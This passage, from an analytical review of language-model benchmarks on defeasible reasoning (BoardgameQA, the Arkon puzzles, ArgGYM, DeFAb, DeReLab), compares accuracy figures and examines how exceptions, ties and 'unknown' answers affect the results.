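| | 3 | 34% | 34% | 32% | 31% |
| T5 XXL, fine-tuned | 1 | 92% | 91% | 95% | 36% |
| | 2 | 70% | 79% | 50% | 24% |
| | 3 | 60% | 77% | 26% | 17% |
| PaLM 62B, prompt-tuned | 1 | 86% | 88% | 80% | 31% |
| | 2 | 67% | 72% | 59% | 35% |
| | 3 | 59% | 88% | 1% | 1% |
| PaLM 540B, few-shot | 1 | 54% | 73% | 15% | 15% |
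| | 2 | 54% | 72% | 18% | 17% |
| | 3 | 49% | 60% | 26% | 27% |

The first column of percentages looks like what one would expect if conflicts were piling up beyond the models' ability to resolve them. The next two columns suggest something else. Between one hop and three, T5 lost 322 correct answers out of 1,000, and 230 of them were on items whose correct label was "unknown". The prompt-tuned PaLM did just as well on definite items at three hops as at one. Its whole decline came from the "unknown" items, of which it recognised 268 at one hop and 2 at three. (The text of the paper assigns the 2 to two hops, so the counts for two and three hops may have changed places.)

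Kazemi and colleagues suggest that as the number of possible proofs grows, a model can't check them all and conclude that none works, so it starts on one without establishing that it works. If so, much of the decline comes from the difficulty of exhaustive search, which would exist even without exceptions.

Choosing the wrong one of two conflicting rules at the last hop should instead turn "proved" into "disproved" or the reverse. Such reversals were fairly rare. At one, two and three hops, they made up 4%, 10% and 11% of the definite items for T5; 6%, 5% and 10% for the prompt-tuned PaLM; and 12%, 12% and 13% for the few-shot PaLM.

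These figures probably overstate the models' reasoning ability, though. In about half of the definite items, the last hop involves no conflict, so only one rule bears directly on the question. The label is "proved" if that rule's conclusion matches the question and "disproved" if it contradicts it, which a model can see without deriving anything. Presumably for this reason, Kazemi and colleagues built a second version with only definite items, all of which have a conflict at the last hop. They mention a spurious correlation that would otherwise make reasoning unnecessary. The results followed a similar pattern to those with three labels, except that T5 did better at two hops, so the "unknown" items don't fully explain the pattern.

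### Varying the conflicts

In a more direct experiment, Kazemi and colleagues kept the number of hops at two and set the probability of a conflict at each step to 0, 0.2, 0.5 or 0.8. All four models in the table became steadily less accurate as conflicts became more common. BERT was above chance at 0 and 0.2, but close to chance at 0.5 and 0.8.

This is the paper's best evidence that conflicts themselves make reasoning harder, but it doesn't isolate their effect. Each conflict adds a rule and a preference, and usually further premises with their own rules and facts, so the text gets longer and there are more possible proofs. Extra material can lower accuracy even when no conflict is involved. In another of the paper's experiments, one irrelevant fact per step did the trained models little harm, but two per step lowered their accuracy substantially. To separate the two effects, one could add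 irrelevant rules and preferences to each conflict-free item to match the number of extra ones in its counterpart.

Kazemi and colleagues also compared datasets with different mixtures of the two conflict types. Models did slightly better when most conflicts were Type 1. They suggest this is because the model can ignore the losing rule in Type 1, while in Type 2 it has to establish that the preferred rule lacks a premise. This fits the earlier point about the difficulty of showing that something cannot be proved. However, the description of the experiment contradicts itself: it gives the "mostly Type 1" dataset a Type 1 probability of 0.2, which under the algorithm would make most of its conflicts Type 2. If the numbers are right and the names are wrong, models did slightly better when most conflicts were Type 2. An error in the numbers seems more likely, because the reported result then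 agrees with the explanation, but such a small and uncertain difference is weak evidence that Type 1 conflicts are easier.

The trained models also did better with either lopsided mixture than with an even one. Kazemi and colleagues think this is because a model then mostly has to learn one way of resolving conflicts. It could learn that in this dataset the preferred rule usually wins, or usually fails, without learning to check the premises.

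All of these results come from a single run per model because of cost. Across ten training runs of BERT on each dataset, the standard deviations ranged from 0.3 to 2.6. Variation of that size could explain a "slight" difference but not the fall from one hop to two.

### Right labels with wrong proofs

Because T5 and PaLM wrote out their proofs, Kazemi and colleagues could check whether a correct label rested on correct reasoning. For two-hop items that a model had correctly labelled "proved" or "disproved", they compared the rules it used and the conflicts it resolved with those in the correct proof. They also examined 50 proofs per model by hand.

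All three models were fairly good at choosing the right rules, but the trained ones were much better than the few-shot PaLM at resolving the conflicts. Every model often reached the right label through a wrong proof, though the prompt-tuned PaLM did so less often than the others.

The printed examples show models getting preferences wrong in several ways. In one, two rules outrank Rule 1, but the few-shot PaLM ranks Rule 1 above one of them. In another, it applies a preference between two rules that do not conflict, but still reaches the right label. In a third, the prompt-tuned PaLM treats a preferred rule as an untriggered defeater. It fails to prove that the dachshund leaves the owl's king alone, although a given fact and another rule prove this and so trigger the preferred rule.

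In both items printed in full, the few-shot PaLM makes the mistake of applying a rule without checking whether the rule that outranks it also applies. In the two-hop item, it concludes from Rule 4 that the woodpecker does not call the vampire before checking whether Rule 3, which ranks higher and has the opposite conclusion, applies. It considers Rule 3 only in the next step, and misreads it. As Kazemi and colleagues remark, the model was lucky, because Rule 3 did not apply. The same omission was also harmless in the three-hop item.

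BoardgameQA's design allows this kind of luck. In every Type 2 conflict, the preferred rule cannot be applied, so a model that ignores it can still reach the right label. A benchmark that records only the final label counts this exception-ignoring procedure as resolving the conflict. The procedure would fail in Type 1 conflicts where both rules are triggered, so accuracy on those items alone would be a far better measure of whether a model follows stated preferences.

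Both proofs also contain errors unrelated to preferences. In the three-hop item, the model invents a rule, then treats one premise as enough for a rule that requires two. It also misreads that rule's conclusion as its opposite, which leads to the wrong answer. This could be called a tracking failure only in the sense that the model loses track of the whole derivation, rather than of which exception applies.

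### The harder version and the answer "unknown"

*BIG-Bench Extra Hard* (2025) includes a new version of BoardgameQA among its 23 reasoning tasks. Each task replaces one in BIG-Bench Hard, an older collection on which the best models had come close to perfect scores. The new version of BoardgameQA changes the prompt and uses six to eight hops, up from at most three in the 2023 experiments.

More hops can make an item much larger. If every pass through the original procedure left two premises to establish, a three-hop item would need 7 passes that add rules, and an eight-hop item would need 255. Real items should be smaller, because most of the rule templates have only one premise. Adding hops lengthens the proof but adds no exceptions to exceptions. A low score on the harder version is therefore evidence about how models handle long derivations with conflicts along the way, as it was on the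 2023 version.

The trained models of 2023 answered "unknown" too rarely as the number of hops increased, whereas *BIG-Bench Extra Hard* reports that models now give this answer too often. Few-shot PaLM's share of "unknown" answers was already rising, from 15% at one hop to 27% at three, though it was still below the correct share of one third.

A model that loses a link in a long proof would be likely to answer "unknown" too often. If it misses a fact or resolves a conflict wrongly early in the derivation, the next rule lacks a premise and the derivation stops. The model then finds neither a proof nor a disproof, so it answers "unknown". By contrast, a mistake about which rule prevails at the last hop would usually reverse the answer. Most of the conflicts in an eight-hop item are far from the last hop, so even a model whose only weakness was conflict resolution would often answer "unknown".

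Another possibility concerns the convention behind Type 2 conflicts. A cautious reader might keep the rule about respecting the cat because the item doesn't mention whether the dog respects the cat. The preferred rule might still apply, so this reader would leave the conflict unresolved and answer "unknown". This is a different reading of the instructions, and arguably a sensible one outside a board game.

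It would also be costly. Suppose every rule has one premise and the settings are the defaults of 2023. A Type 2 conflict then occurs at each hop with probability $0.5 \times 0.5 = 0.25$, and the cautious reader gets a definite item right only if none occurs. The chance of that after $d$ hops is

$$0.75^d,$$

which is 75% at one hop, 42% at three, 18% at six and 10% at eight. This reader makes no mistake in tracking the rules and never confuses an exception with a counter-exception, yet its accuracy on definite items falls smoothly towards zero as "depth" increases, and every one of its errors is an "unknown".

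Comparing items of equal length with and without Type 2 conflicts could distinguish the two explanations. A model that loses links in the chain of reasoning should do badly on both kinds of item. A model that reads the rules cautiously should fail only on the items with Type 2 conflicts, and should improve sharply if the prompt states that a rule applies only if the item shows that its condition holds.

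Newer scores are available for the whole collection, *BIG-Bench Extra Hard*. When it appeared at the ACL conference in 2025, the best general-purpose model scored 23.9% and the best reasoning model 54.2%. Leaderboard scores in 2026 are higher. On LLM Stats' *BIG-Bench Extra Hard* page, which covers nine models, Google's Gemma 4 31B is first with 74.4%. On Price Per Token's *BBEH Leaderboard*, which covers 24, DeepSeek V4 Flash was first in October 2026 with 67.3%, ahead of DeepSeek V4 Pro with 64.9% and GPT-5 with 64.1%.

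These scores may not all be on the same scale. LLM Stats gives a range of 9.8% to 44.8% for the best models at the start, which doesn't match the figures in the ACL version. More importantly, each score is an average over 23 tasks that include humour, geometry and calculations with dates. If the tasks count equally, an average of 74.4% is compatible with any score from 0% to 100% on BoardgameQA.

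Measuring the current level would not be difficult. Inspect Evals' *BIG-Bench Extra Hard*, a ready-made test program, can run the BoardgameQA task by itself, and the full collection averages only about 200 questions per task. Counting the answers by correct label, as was done in 2023, would show whether the newest models still answer "unknown" too often.

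## Rule chains generated from defeasible logic

Some of the Arkon puzzles of Tachmazidis and colleagues stack one exception on another, which BoardgameQA never does. The puzzles come from families of rule sets that logicians designed in 2001 to measure the speed of defeasible-logic solvers. Tachmazidis and colleagues turned each rule into an English sentence. A program can generate a rule set of any size and a solver can compute the correct answer, so in principle the method could test any defeat depth.

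Most of the families have no conflicting rules, so their defeat depth is 0. Besides the simple chains, they include *circles*, in which the rules lead back to their starting point and nothing follows unless a separate fact starts the inference. Chains and circles also have a strict version, which leaves out the word "typically". In a *directed acyclic graph*, each rule has several premises, and most conclusions serve as premises for more than one later rule. The trees of disputes, called *hierarchies*, have a defeat depth of 1. Defeat depth grows with the size of the rule set only in the *levels* family.

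### A cascade of five levels

Tachmazidis and colleagues tested the levels family with $n = 5$. Creatures 0 to 4 are each typically Arkons, but each is typically not an Arkon if the next creature is one. No rule makes creature 5 an Arkon.

Defeasible logic accepts a conclusion by default if a rule for it applies and every rule against it either lacks a premise or is overridden by a stronger rule. Strict rules and facts take precedence over these defaults. Creature 4 is therefore an Arkon, because the only rule against it lacks its premise, that creature 5 is an Arkon. For creature 3, both rules apply and neither is stronger, so the logic accepts neither conclusion. The rule against creature 2 then lacks its premise, so creature 2 is an Arkon. In the same way, the rules for and against creature 1 tie, so creature 0 is an Arkon.

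Adding the fact that creature 5 is an Arkon changes every result:

| Creature | Defeasible logic | Defeasible logic, if creature 5 is an Arkon | Dung's grounded extension |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Arkon | tie | Arkon |
| 3 | tie | Arkon | undecided |
| 2 | Arkon | tie | undecided |
| 1 | tie | Arkon | undecided |
| 0 | Arkon | tie | undecided |

The last column shows the result of applying Dung's cautious procedure to the original rules, without the extra fact. The arguments for and against creature 3 attack each other, so neither enters the extension. The argument against creature 2 depends on creature 3 being an Arkon. Nothing in the extension defeats that argument, so creature 2 stays undecided, and so do creatures 1 and 0. In defeasible logic, the tie over creature 3 doesn't leave the later creatures undecided, because a tie counts as a failure to establish the premise.

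The correct answer about creature 0 therefore depends on the convention for ties as well as on the number of levels. Stated preferences between rules can remove the dependence on the convention. In the ranked version of the family, the exception outranks the default for creatures 1 and 3. Without the extra fact, no ties remain, and both methods make creature 0 an Arkon. But the rules for creatures 0, 2 and 4 still have no stated preference, so all three creatures end in ties if creature 5 is an Arkon.

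### What GPT-4o did in 2024

Tachmazidis and colleagues gave GPT-4o eight rule sets in four variants each. Creature 0 was provably an Arkon in only half of the variants, and the sentences were either in sequence or shuffled. The researchers told the model it was an expert on defeasible reasoning and asked it to think step by step. They counted 25 of the 32 answers as correct. GPT-4o is now an old model, so the experiment is interesting mainly for where the seven errors occurred.

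One of GPT-4o's errors came on a graph whose sentences had been shuffled. The testers had broken the chain of inference by giving one creature a different number, and GPT-4o used the expected number instead. It detected the break when the same sentences were in order.

The other six errors were all in the levels family. GPT-4o failed all four variants of the unranked cascade and the two variants of the ranked one in which creature 0 was not provably an Arkon. The size of the rule sets doesn't explain these errors. GPT-4o correctly answered all four variants of the hierarchy, which had 16 facts, 20 rules and ten preferences, while the levels puzzles had only ten rules each.

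The hierarchy is shallower than the cascade, but it also has a preference for every conflict. Tachmazidis and colleagues trace the errors in the ranked cascade to creature 2, for which two rules conflicted with no preference between them. GPT-4o accepted one conclusion, whereas defeasible logic accepts neither. The paper does not include the altered rules, but stating that creature 5 is an Arkon would produce this tie. In the two ranked variants that GPT-4o got right, preferences and missing premises determined the answer.

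The errors may therefore come from unresolved conflicts and have little to do with depth. The prompt did not tell GPT-4o how to treat a tie, and a reader who followed Dung and left creature 0 undecided in the unranked cascade would also have disagreed with the answer key. The correct answers are weak evidence too, because a model that ignored every exception and always answered "Arkon" would also have scored two out of four on the ranked cascade. Because $n$ was always 5, the experiment cannot show whether accuracy falls, or zigzags, as levels are added.

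A designer could make the cascade a good test of depth with a small change: fix the number of levels at ten, rank every exception above the default it opposes, and add the fact that creature $k$ is an Arkon. Nothing above creature $k$ would then affect whether creature 0 is an Arkon. Creature $k-1$ is not an Arkon, creature $k-2$ is, and so on down, so creature 0 is an Arkon exactly when $k$ is even. Varying $k$ from 1 to 10 would change the depth without changing the length of the text. It would also change the number of hops, so the designer would need ordinary chains of $k$ steps for comparison.

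### ArgGYM and its answer keys

*ArgGYM* (Deveci, Tan Çalık and colleagues, 2026) generates rule sets on a much larger scale and requires more than a yes-or-no answer. The rule sets follow ASPIC+, a framework that builds arguments from premises and rules and then applies Dung's theory to them. ASPIC+ includes *undermining*, an attack on a premise, as well as rebutting and undercutting. Some premises, called axioms, are immune to attack, and so are conclusions that follow by a strict rule.

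The generator takes a task, a level from 1 to 15, a way of comparing arguments and a random seed. It draws a candidate theory with meaningless names such as "ls2" and "ik2". It then checks that the theory contains the structure the task is meant to test, and a symbolic engine computes which claims hold. If either step fails, the generator discards the candidate. The fixed benchmark contains 1,440 problems, 120 for each of 12 tasks.

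Deveci and colleagues checked the answer key by running a second, separately written engine on every theory, including versions altered by updates or by the reference solutions. Over 11,400 evaluations, the two engines gave every claim the same status. Unlike the GPT-4o experiment, ArgGYM also specifies its conventions. Nearly all tasks use the grounded extension, and the prompt includes rules for comparing arguments wherever these could affect the answer.

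ASPIC+ offers several ways to make that comparison. Suppose one argument uses rule A and then rule B to conclude that a shop is open, while another uses rule C to conclude that it is closed. All the premises are certain, B outranks C, and C outranks A. The *last-link* principle compares only the final rules, B and C, so the shop is open. The *weakest-link* principle uses all the rules, and its result depends on how one compares the two sets. In the *elitist* version, an argument is weaker if one of its rules ranks below every rule in the other argument. A ranks below C, so the first argument is weaker and the shop is closed. In the *democratic* version, an argument is weaker if each of its rules ranks below some rule in the other. C ranks below B, so the second argument is weaker and the shop is open.

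ArgGYM uses all four combinations. Gemini 3.8 Flash, the highest-scoring model, solved 92.9% of the last-link problems and 71.8% of the weakest-link ones. The two sets used different theories, so the gap might not come from the principle. In a more controlled test, Deveci and colleagues took 60 weakest-link theories and asked Qwen3.5-4B, a small open model, about the same claims under last-link. Its success rate rose from 16.7% to 26.7%. Switching 60 other theories from last-link to weakest-link lowered its success rate from 23.3% to 20.0%, a difference well within chance.

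A model that misapplies the principle will get some single exceptions wrong because it misjudges which of two arguments defeats the other. If deeper theories contain more of these comparisons, the model's accuracy will fall with depth even if it handles reinstatement perfectly.

### Complete answers and partial ones

The model analyses a theory in six of the tasks. In the other six, it changes a theory by adding preferences, building a counterargument with or without strict rules, overturning a conclusion, rescuing one, or doing both at once. The engine then runs the changed theory and accepts any permitted change that has the required effect and is at most twice as long as the shortest known solution.

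The main measure is complete-task success, which requires every part of the answer to be correct. Across 18 models with various reasoning settings, it ranged from 0% for Qwen3.5-0.8B to 82.4% for Gemini 3.8 Flash at high reasoning effort. Deveci and colleagues did not test Claude or OpenAI's proprietary models, so other current systems might score higher.

Each task also has its own formula for a partial score from 0 to 100. The table gives both measures for the two models at high effort on the analysis tasks.

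| What the model must find | Gemini 3.8 Flash, complete | Gemini 3.8 Flash, partial | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, complete | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, partial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A formal theory equivalent to an English description | 99.2% | 97.5 | 67.5% | 91.5 |
| All the premises and rules that support a claim | 85.8% | 94.3 | 60.0% | 60.1 |
| Where the support for a claim fails, and why | 57.5% | 93.6 | 50.8% | 88.2 |
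| Whether each listed claim is justified, overruled or undecided | 61.7% | 97.1 | 34.2% | 89.7 |
| Whether claims hold under a stated standard of acceptance | 98.3% | 99.8 | 15.8% | 72.2 |
| Which claims change status after an update | 86.7% | 98.3 | 46.7% | 83.0 |

The gaps between complete and partial scores are large partly because one wrong claim makes the whole answer count as wrong. If models made mistakes on each claim independently, the chance of getting a whole list right would be the product of the chances of getting each claim right. Deveci and colleagues calculated this product for the task in which models judge a list of claims. In 45 of the 47 comparisons where a model solved anything, it got more complete answers than the product predicts. Mistakes therefore cluster in particular problems, either because some theories are harder than others or because one mistake leads to more.

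The second possibility would be expected in a theory with stacked defeaters, because a model that wrongly accepts an argument near the top will misjudge the claims that depend on it lower down. The data cannot distinguish this from differences in difficulty, but they are evidence against the simplest version of tracking failure, in which mistakes are independent.

### Diagnosing a defeat

The task in the table's third row, which Deveci and colleagues call defeat diagnosis, comes closest to testing stacked exceptions. The model receives an unjustified claim and must name each point where the claim's support fails, the defeater responsible and the type of attack. If an attack on that defeater fails, the model must sometimes also name the rule that stops the attack.

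In the museum example, a 15-year-old girl who comes with a tour group in January gets in free. The free-entry rule defeats the duty to pay, and it still applies because the January rule defeats the tour-group rule that would otherwise block it. A full diagnosis would include both the free-entry rule and the January rule, which is the third defeater in the stack.

In the problem that Deveci and colleagues print, support fails at three points. A contrary premise undermines one premise, and an undercut and a rebuttal cause the other two failures. The undercut and the rebuttal are each attacked, but another rule blocks each attack. A model that missed both attacks and the rules that block them would still be correct to answer "overruled".

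Gemini 3.8 Flash completed 57.5% of these diagnoses, and its partial score averaged 93.6. Complete answers score 100, so the 51 incomplete ones averaged about 85, which means they were mostly right. In problems that require rules to protect a defeater, those rules count for 25 of the 100 points, so an answer that is wrong only in omitting them scores at least 75. But an answer that gets one of three points of failure wrong can score about 80, so the averages don't show which layer caused the errors.

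More reasoning didn't improve Gemini 3.8 Flash's score on diagnosis, which stayed at 57.5% at low, medium and high effort while its success rate on the whole benchmark rose from 61.5% to 82.4%. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview did slightly better on diagnosis, with 60.8% at high effort, but much worse overall. Flash's unchanged score suggests that it makes a consistent mistake or reads the instructions differently from how the answer key was written, because random slips should have become less frequent with more reasoning. Comparing individual answers across the three settings would test this, since different sets of failures can give the same score.

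### Levels, hops and undecided claims

The rate of complete success falls at higher ArgGYM levels. Between levels 1–5 and levels 11–15, it fell from 88.1% to 76.5% for Gemini 3.8 Flash and from 57.5% to 35.0% for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. With thinking turned on, Qwen3.5-27B's rate on judging lists of claims fell from 72.5% to 10.0%, although its partial score fell only from 95.1 to 84.5.

Depending on the task, a higher level may add longer derivations, more branches, more attackers and defenders, irrelevant material or extra goals, so these levels are not defeat depths. Deveci and colleagues describe them as increasing structural richness and warn that they are not a calibrated scale of difficulty.

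They then tried to find out which of these features matter, using 20 combinations of model and reasoning setting (without Gemini). On lists of claims, accuracy was lower for longer derivations in 19 of the 20 combinations and for claims whose correct status was "undecided" in 16. With derivation length and "undecided" status held fixed, neither the number of claims nor the level was associated with lower accuracy in any combination.

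In BoardgameQA, depth means the length of a derivation, counted in reasoning hops. The result therefore supports the view that long derivations are hard, but it does not show that stacked defeaters are. The results on undecided claims resemble GPT-4o's failures in the cascade. Models seem to have difficulty leaving a conflict unresolved. This is a separate problem from reversing a verdict at each layer, because a ranked chain of defeaters resolves every conflict.

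In a broader analysis of all 12 tasks, level on its own predicted lower success in 11. Once Deveci and colleagues controlled for derivation length, the number of attackers and other structural features, they detected an effect of level in only one. The estimates are imprecise, so level may still have some effect in the others. For lists of claims, the controlled estimate is −0.59 in log-odds per standard deviation of level, with a 95% interval from −1.47 to 0.43.

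Neither the main results nor this analysis gives accuracy by defeat depth or compares reinstated claims with claims that were never attacked. Both kinds of claim have the status "justified", so even a breakdown by correct answer would not separate them. ArgGYM therefore cannot yet show whether models' errors follow a parity pattern.

For each justified claim in the generated theories, the engine could record the round of Dung's procedure in which an argument for it first enters the grounded extension. Claims that depend on reinstatement enter after the first round. If accuracy fell from one round to the next among claims with equally long derivations, that would be direct evidence that reinstatement is difficult for models.

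### Changing the words and keeping the logic

ArgGYM's theories are mostly symbolic and the Arkon puzzles are in English, so a model's score could depend more on how well it reads one of these forms than on how well it handles exceptions. In the formalisation task, where the model translates an English description into formal rules, Gemini 3.8 Flash succeeded 99.2% of the time. Its failures in diagnosis are therefore unlikely to come from confusion about what a rule or a preference is. GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, succeeded only 14.2% of the time at high effort, so the form of the rules could be a large part of the difficulty for weaker models.

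Deveci and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-4B by reinforcement learning, using the engine's verdicts as the reward. Complete success on new ArgGYM problems rose from 20.4% to 53.3%. Most of the gain came from tasks that change a theory, where success rose from 24.4% to 80.0%, compared with a rise from 16.4% to 26.6% on the analysis tasks.

Little of this carried over to problems in ordinary English. On BoardgameQA, the model's accuracy rose from 92.8% to 93.9%, with a gain of 4.4 points at three hops and a loss of 1.2 at one. The starting score shows that the original BoardgameQA is now easy even for a small model. On LogicBench, another reasoning benchmark, training lowered accuracy on yes-or-no questions about nonmonotonic reasoning by 2.0 points. The largest losses were 6.7 points on one type of reasoning about exceptions and 6.3 on reasoning about priorities. Training on symbolic defeaters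 does not reliably improve reasoning about exceptions in prose, and may have worsened it on LogicBench.

*DeFAb* (Cooper, Sadhu and Velasquez, 2026) compares two prompt styles, "direct" and "structured", by giving each model the same 336 logical tasks in both. The tasks test *abduction*, which means finding a hypothesis that would explain an observation or restore a missing conclusion. The model receives a small theory based on the Gene Ontology, a curated database of what genes and their products do. It must supply a missing fact, a missing rule or an exception, and a program works out the consequences.

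Cooper and colleagues give a toy example in which the theory that birds fly is challenged by an observation of a penguin. A good answer withdraws the prediction that the penguin flies but keeps the correct predictions about other birds. To do this, the model has to write a rule instead of applying existing rules to a case.

The six models included versions of GPT, Claude, DeepSeek and Kimi. Two of the six solved every task in both styles. Some of the others did much better in one style than in the other, although the logic was the same. From the scores alone, these models would seem able to reason in one wording but not in the other.

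Of 4,032 answers, 1,054 failed, mostly because the model did not deliver a usable answer. In 652 of these, the model did not give an answer in the required form, and in another 366 it reached the limit of 4,096 tokens. Only 36 answers, fewer than 1% of the total, were well formed but failed to solve the problem. The true share could be higher, since some of the unfinished answers might also have been wrong. In ArgGYM, by contrast, 82.6% of the 11,671 failed answers to analysis tasks contained a wrong judgement, and only six failed on layout alone.

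DeFAb provides little evidence about defeat depth because each task requires at most one exception, and only 36 of the 336 tasks require any. Those 36 are also easy, because every rule in the dataset has a single fact about one entity as its condition, so an exception that names only the observed entity, such as one particular penguin, can pass. A simple symbolic program solved all 336 tasks this way. Cooper and colleagues are developing a harder version in which the exception must also cover other relevant cases. That version would test how widely a model applies an exception rather than how many exceptions it can stack.

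## DeReLab: exceptions that arrive one at a time

BoardgameQA, the Arkon puzzles and ArgGYM all give the model its rules and facts at once. *DERELAB* (Sadhu, Shahad and Marino, 2026) reveals them one at a time and repeats the question after each. The benchmark can therefore show whether a model withdraws a conclusion when an exception turns up, and whether it returns to that conclusion when something defeats the exception.

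DeReLab has two kinds of puzzle. In *default reasoning*, a chain of general rules leads from what an object is to a property it probably has. In *inheritance*, a property of a broad class passes down to its subclasses unless something blocks it. The classes form either a single line or a tree, and in a tree a block on one branch must not affect neighbouring branches. As in the Arkon puzzles, the objects and classes have invented names, such as "Kitylu" and "Atool".

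A program works out the correct answer after every update, using a procedure adapted from a 1990 theory of inheritance by Horty, Thomason and Touretzky. Information about a narrower class overrides information about a broader one. If two pieces of information conflict and neither is about a narrower class, the answer is "unknown". The main test set has 18,390 questions across 900 conversations, 150 for each combination of structure (default chain, line or tree) and difficulty (easy or hard).

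### A defeat and a reinstatement

A short conversation in DeReLab's style might begin with four statements: the Zibber is a tool, tools are generally metallic, metallic objects are generally heavy, and Expert A is generally more reliable than Expert B. The hypothesis is that the Zibber is heavy. In default reasoning, after each update, the model answers one question about the hypothesis and one about the update's effect.

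| Update | Does the information support the hypothesis? | Effect of the update |
|---|---|---|
| None yet | yes | (not asked) |
| Expert B: the Zibber is not metallic | no | weakening |
| Expert A: the Zibber is metallic | yes | strengthening |

Expert B's claim breaks the chain. Expert A's claim then defeats B's, because A is more reliable, and the conclusion holds again. This is reinstatement at a defeat depth of 2. If Expert A had spoken first, B's denial would have had no effect, and the correct answer would have been "yes" throughout.

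The generator randomises which expert speaks first. This can expose a model that always follows the latest speaker, because it gets every answer right when B speaks first but wrongly ends on "no" when A does. A model that never changes its answer makes one mistake when B speaks first and none when A does.

Sometimes Expert A restores the conclusion by adding a rule that tools are generally heavy, which bypasses the broken link in the chain. The answer changes from "no" back to "yes" as before, but B's claim still stands, so this is a new argument for the conclusion and not a reinstatement.

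In inheritance puzzles, a positive statement about a narrow class can override a block on a broader one. DeReLab can shuffle the updates, so the latest relevant one does not always decide the answer.

### Easy and hard conversations

Sadhu and colleagues tested nine models in ten configurations, because they ran Qwen3-32B both with and without extended thinking. The table gives the percentage of correct answers about the hypothesis for seven of these configurations. The other three, Gemma-4-31B, GPT-5-mini and Qwen3-32B with extended thinking, had higher averages over the whole benchmark.

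| Model | Default, easy | Default, hard | Line, easy | Line, hard | Tree, easy | Tree, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-12B | 87.2 | 79.1 | 93.2 | 74.6 | 95.9 | 81.1 |
| Gemma-4-26B-A4B | 79.3 | 75.3 | 88.1 | 59.1 | 94.7 | 71.8 |
| GPT-5.1 | 64.3 | 55.1 | 93.0 | 70.5 | 96.6 | 80.3 |
| Qwen3-32B, no thinking | 78.8 | 65.3 | 90.7 | 62.5 | 91.0 | 68.8 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 50.8 | 31.4 | 85.8 | 53.9 | 73.2 | 36.4 |
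| Gemma-4-E4B | 53.7 | 60.6 | 67.8 | 47.8 | 46.9 | 31.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 47.8 | 39.3 | 67.3 | 43.8 | 60.2 | 39.7 |

Accuracy is lower on the hard puzzles in 20 of the 21 comparisons, but these puzzles are harder in several ways at once. In default reasoning, the chain grows from 5–10 nodes to 10–20, the number of objects from 2–3 to 4–6, and the number of irrelevant attributes from 1–2 to 2–4. The average conversation also grows from about 13 questions to 62. Any of these changes could lower accuracy, and none of them is a change in defeat depth.

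The exception is Gemma-4-E4B, a small model that often keeps its first answer. This might explain its higher score, because the hard conversations have more irrelevant updates, after which a model should keep its answer.

In the tree puzzles, Sadhu and colleagues also measured how much probability a model gave to the correct answer as the number of reasoning hops between the update and the hypothesis grew. For five of the nine configurations in this analysis, the probability fell by 4 to 7 percentage points per extra hop. This is again evidence about long derivations. GPT-5.1 showed no significant decline, yet it was the worst model at withdrawing a conclusion in default reasoning.

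Replacing the invented names with real ones changed the accuracy of seven configurations only slightly on default chains and in no consistent direction on single lines. On trees, all seven improved, Gemma-4-12B by 24 points, so unfamiliar names may account for some of the errors there.

### Accepting support and resisting defeat

The main analysis covers turns where the model's previous answer was "yes". It compares accuracy after an update that supports the hypothesis with accuracy after one that defeats it. If accuracy is higher after supporting updates, Sadhu and colleagues call the difference confirmation bias, after the human tendency to accept evidence for one's beliefs and resist evidence against them.

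All figures in the table are percentages, and only the last column is about inheritance. "First answer kept" is the share of cases in which the model ended with its initial answer even though the correct answer had changed.

| Model | Right after supporting update | Right after defeating update | Defeating update labelled "weakening" | First answer kept | Right after defeating update, inheritance |
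|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 97.0 | 3.5 | 64.3 | 43.3 | 71.2 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 69.7 | 14.9 | 85.1 | 18.9 | 53.5 |
| GPT-5-mini | 87.1 | 20.3 | 95.4 | 2.0 | 99.7 |
| Qwen3-32B, no thinking | 97.6 | 30.7 | 80.3 | 48.3 | 62.3 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 97.8 | 38.1 | 0.0 | 39.6 | 41.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 77.3 | 54.9 | 66.5 | 11.9 | 25.5 |
| Gemma-4-12B | 95.0 | 86.8 | 88.7 | 12.2 | 67.5 |
| Qwen3-32B, thinking | 88.1 | 87.3 | 70.8 | 3.2 | 90.8 |
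| Gemma-4-31B | 99.4 | 90.7 | 97.0 | 4.7 | 68.6 |
| Gemma-4-26B-A4B | 95.4 | 96.1 | 73.2 | 3.5 | 66.4 |

GPT-5.1 was right after 97.0% of supporting updates and 3.5% of defeating ones. A model that always answered "yes" would score 100% and 0%. Of the 19 combinations of model and puzzle type that allowed a full test, 17 showed a statistically significant difference. The larger gaps are unlikely to come from luck in generating the puzzles, because when eight models answered 20 freshly generated sets of easy puzzles, the standard deviation of a model's accuracy never exceeded 5.4 points.

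The same asymmetry appeared in a much smaller experiment. Dhanda (2026), in *DeltaLogic*, asked a question, edited one premise and asked again. Qwen3-1.7B was always right when the edit added support for the statement it was asked about, and always wrong when the edit added a defeating fact or removed the existing support. The smaller Qwen3-0.6B answered "uncertain" after every edit. The experiment shows that such failures occur but gives little evidence of how common they are, because it had only 30 episodes for each of these models and 20 for two larger ones of about 4 billion parameters.

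A model that never revises its answers can still have high overall accuracy if most updates leave the correct answer unchanged. *Belief Revision* (2024) avoids this problem by scoring cases where a belief should change separately from cases where it should stay, then averaging the two scores. A model that never revises can get at most 50% on this average. The same average for GPT-5.1 in DeReLab is 50.3%.

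DeReLab's comparison leaves out the turns that matter most for exceptions to exceptions. Suppose a model correctly answers "no" after Expert B's denial, and Expert A then contradicts B. Sadhu and colleagues exclude this turn because the update supports the hypothesis but the model's previous answer was "no". If the model had wrongly stayed with "yes", the same turn would count as an ordinary supporting update, and repeating "yes" would be scored as correct. GPT-5.1's 97.0% may therefore include reinstatements that it got right only because it never withdrew the conclusion.

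On a sequence of defeats and reinstatements, such a model would produce the same parity pattern as one that ignores exceptions. The published results don't separate reinstating turns from other supporting turns, so they can't confirm that the pattern occurs.

### "No" or "unknown"

The low scores after defeating updates have another possible cause. Expert B's denial undercuts the case that the Zibber is heavy without showing that it is light, so a careful reader could answer "unknown". DeReLab's answer key accepts only "no", so "unknown" counts as an error, just as still answering "yes" does.

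The prompt for inheritance puzzles defines "no" as the answer when something explicitly blocks inheritance for the class in question. In the default reasoning task, the model must decide whether the information supports the hypothesis, but the prompt doesn't explain the difference between "no" and "unknown". GPT-5-mini answered correctly after 99.7% of defeating updates with the inheritance prompt and 20.3% with the default reasoning prompt.

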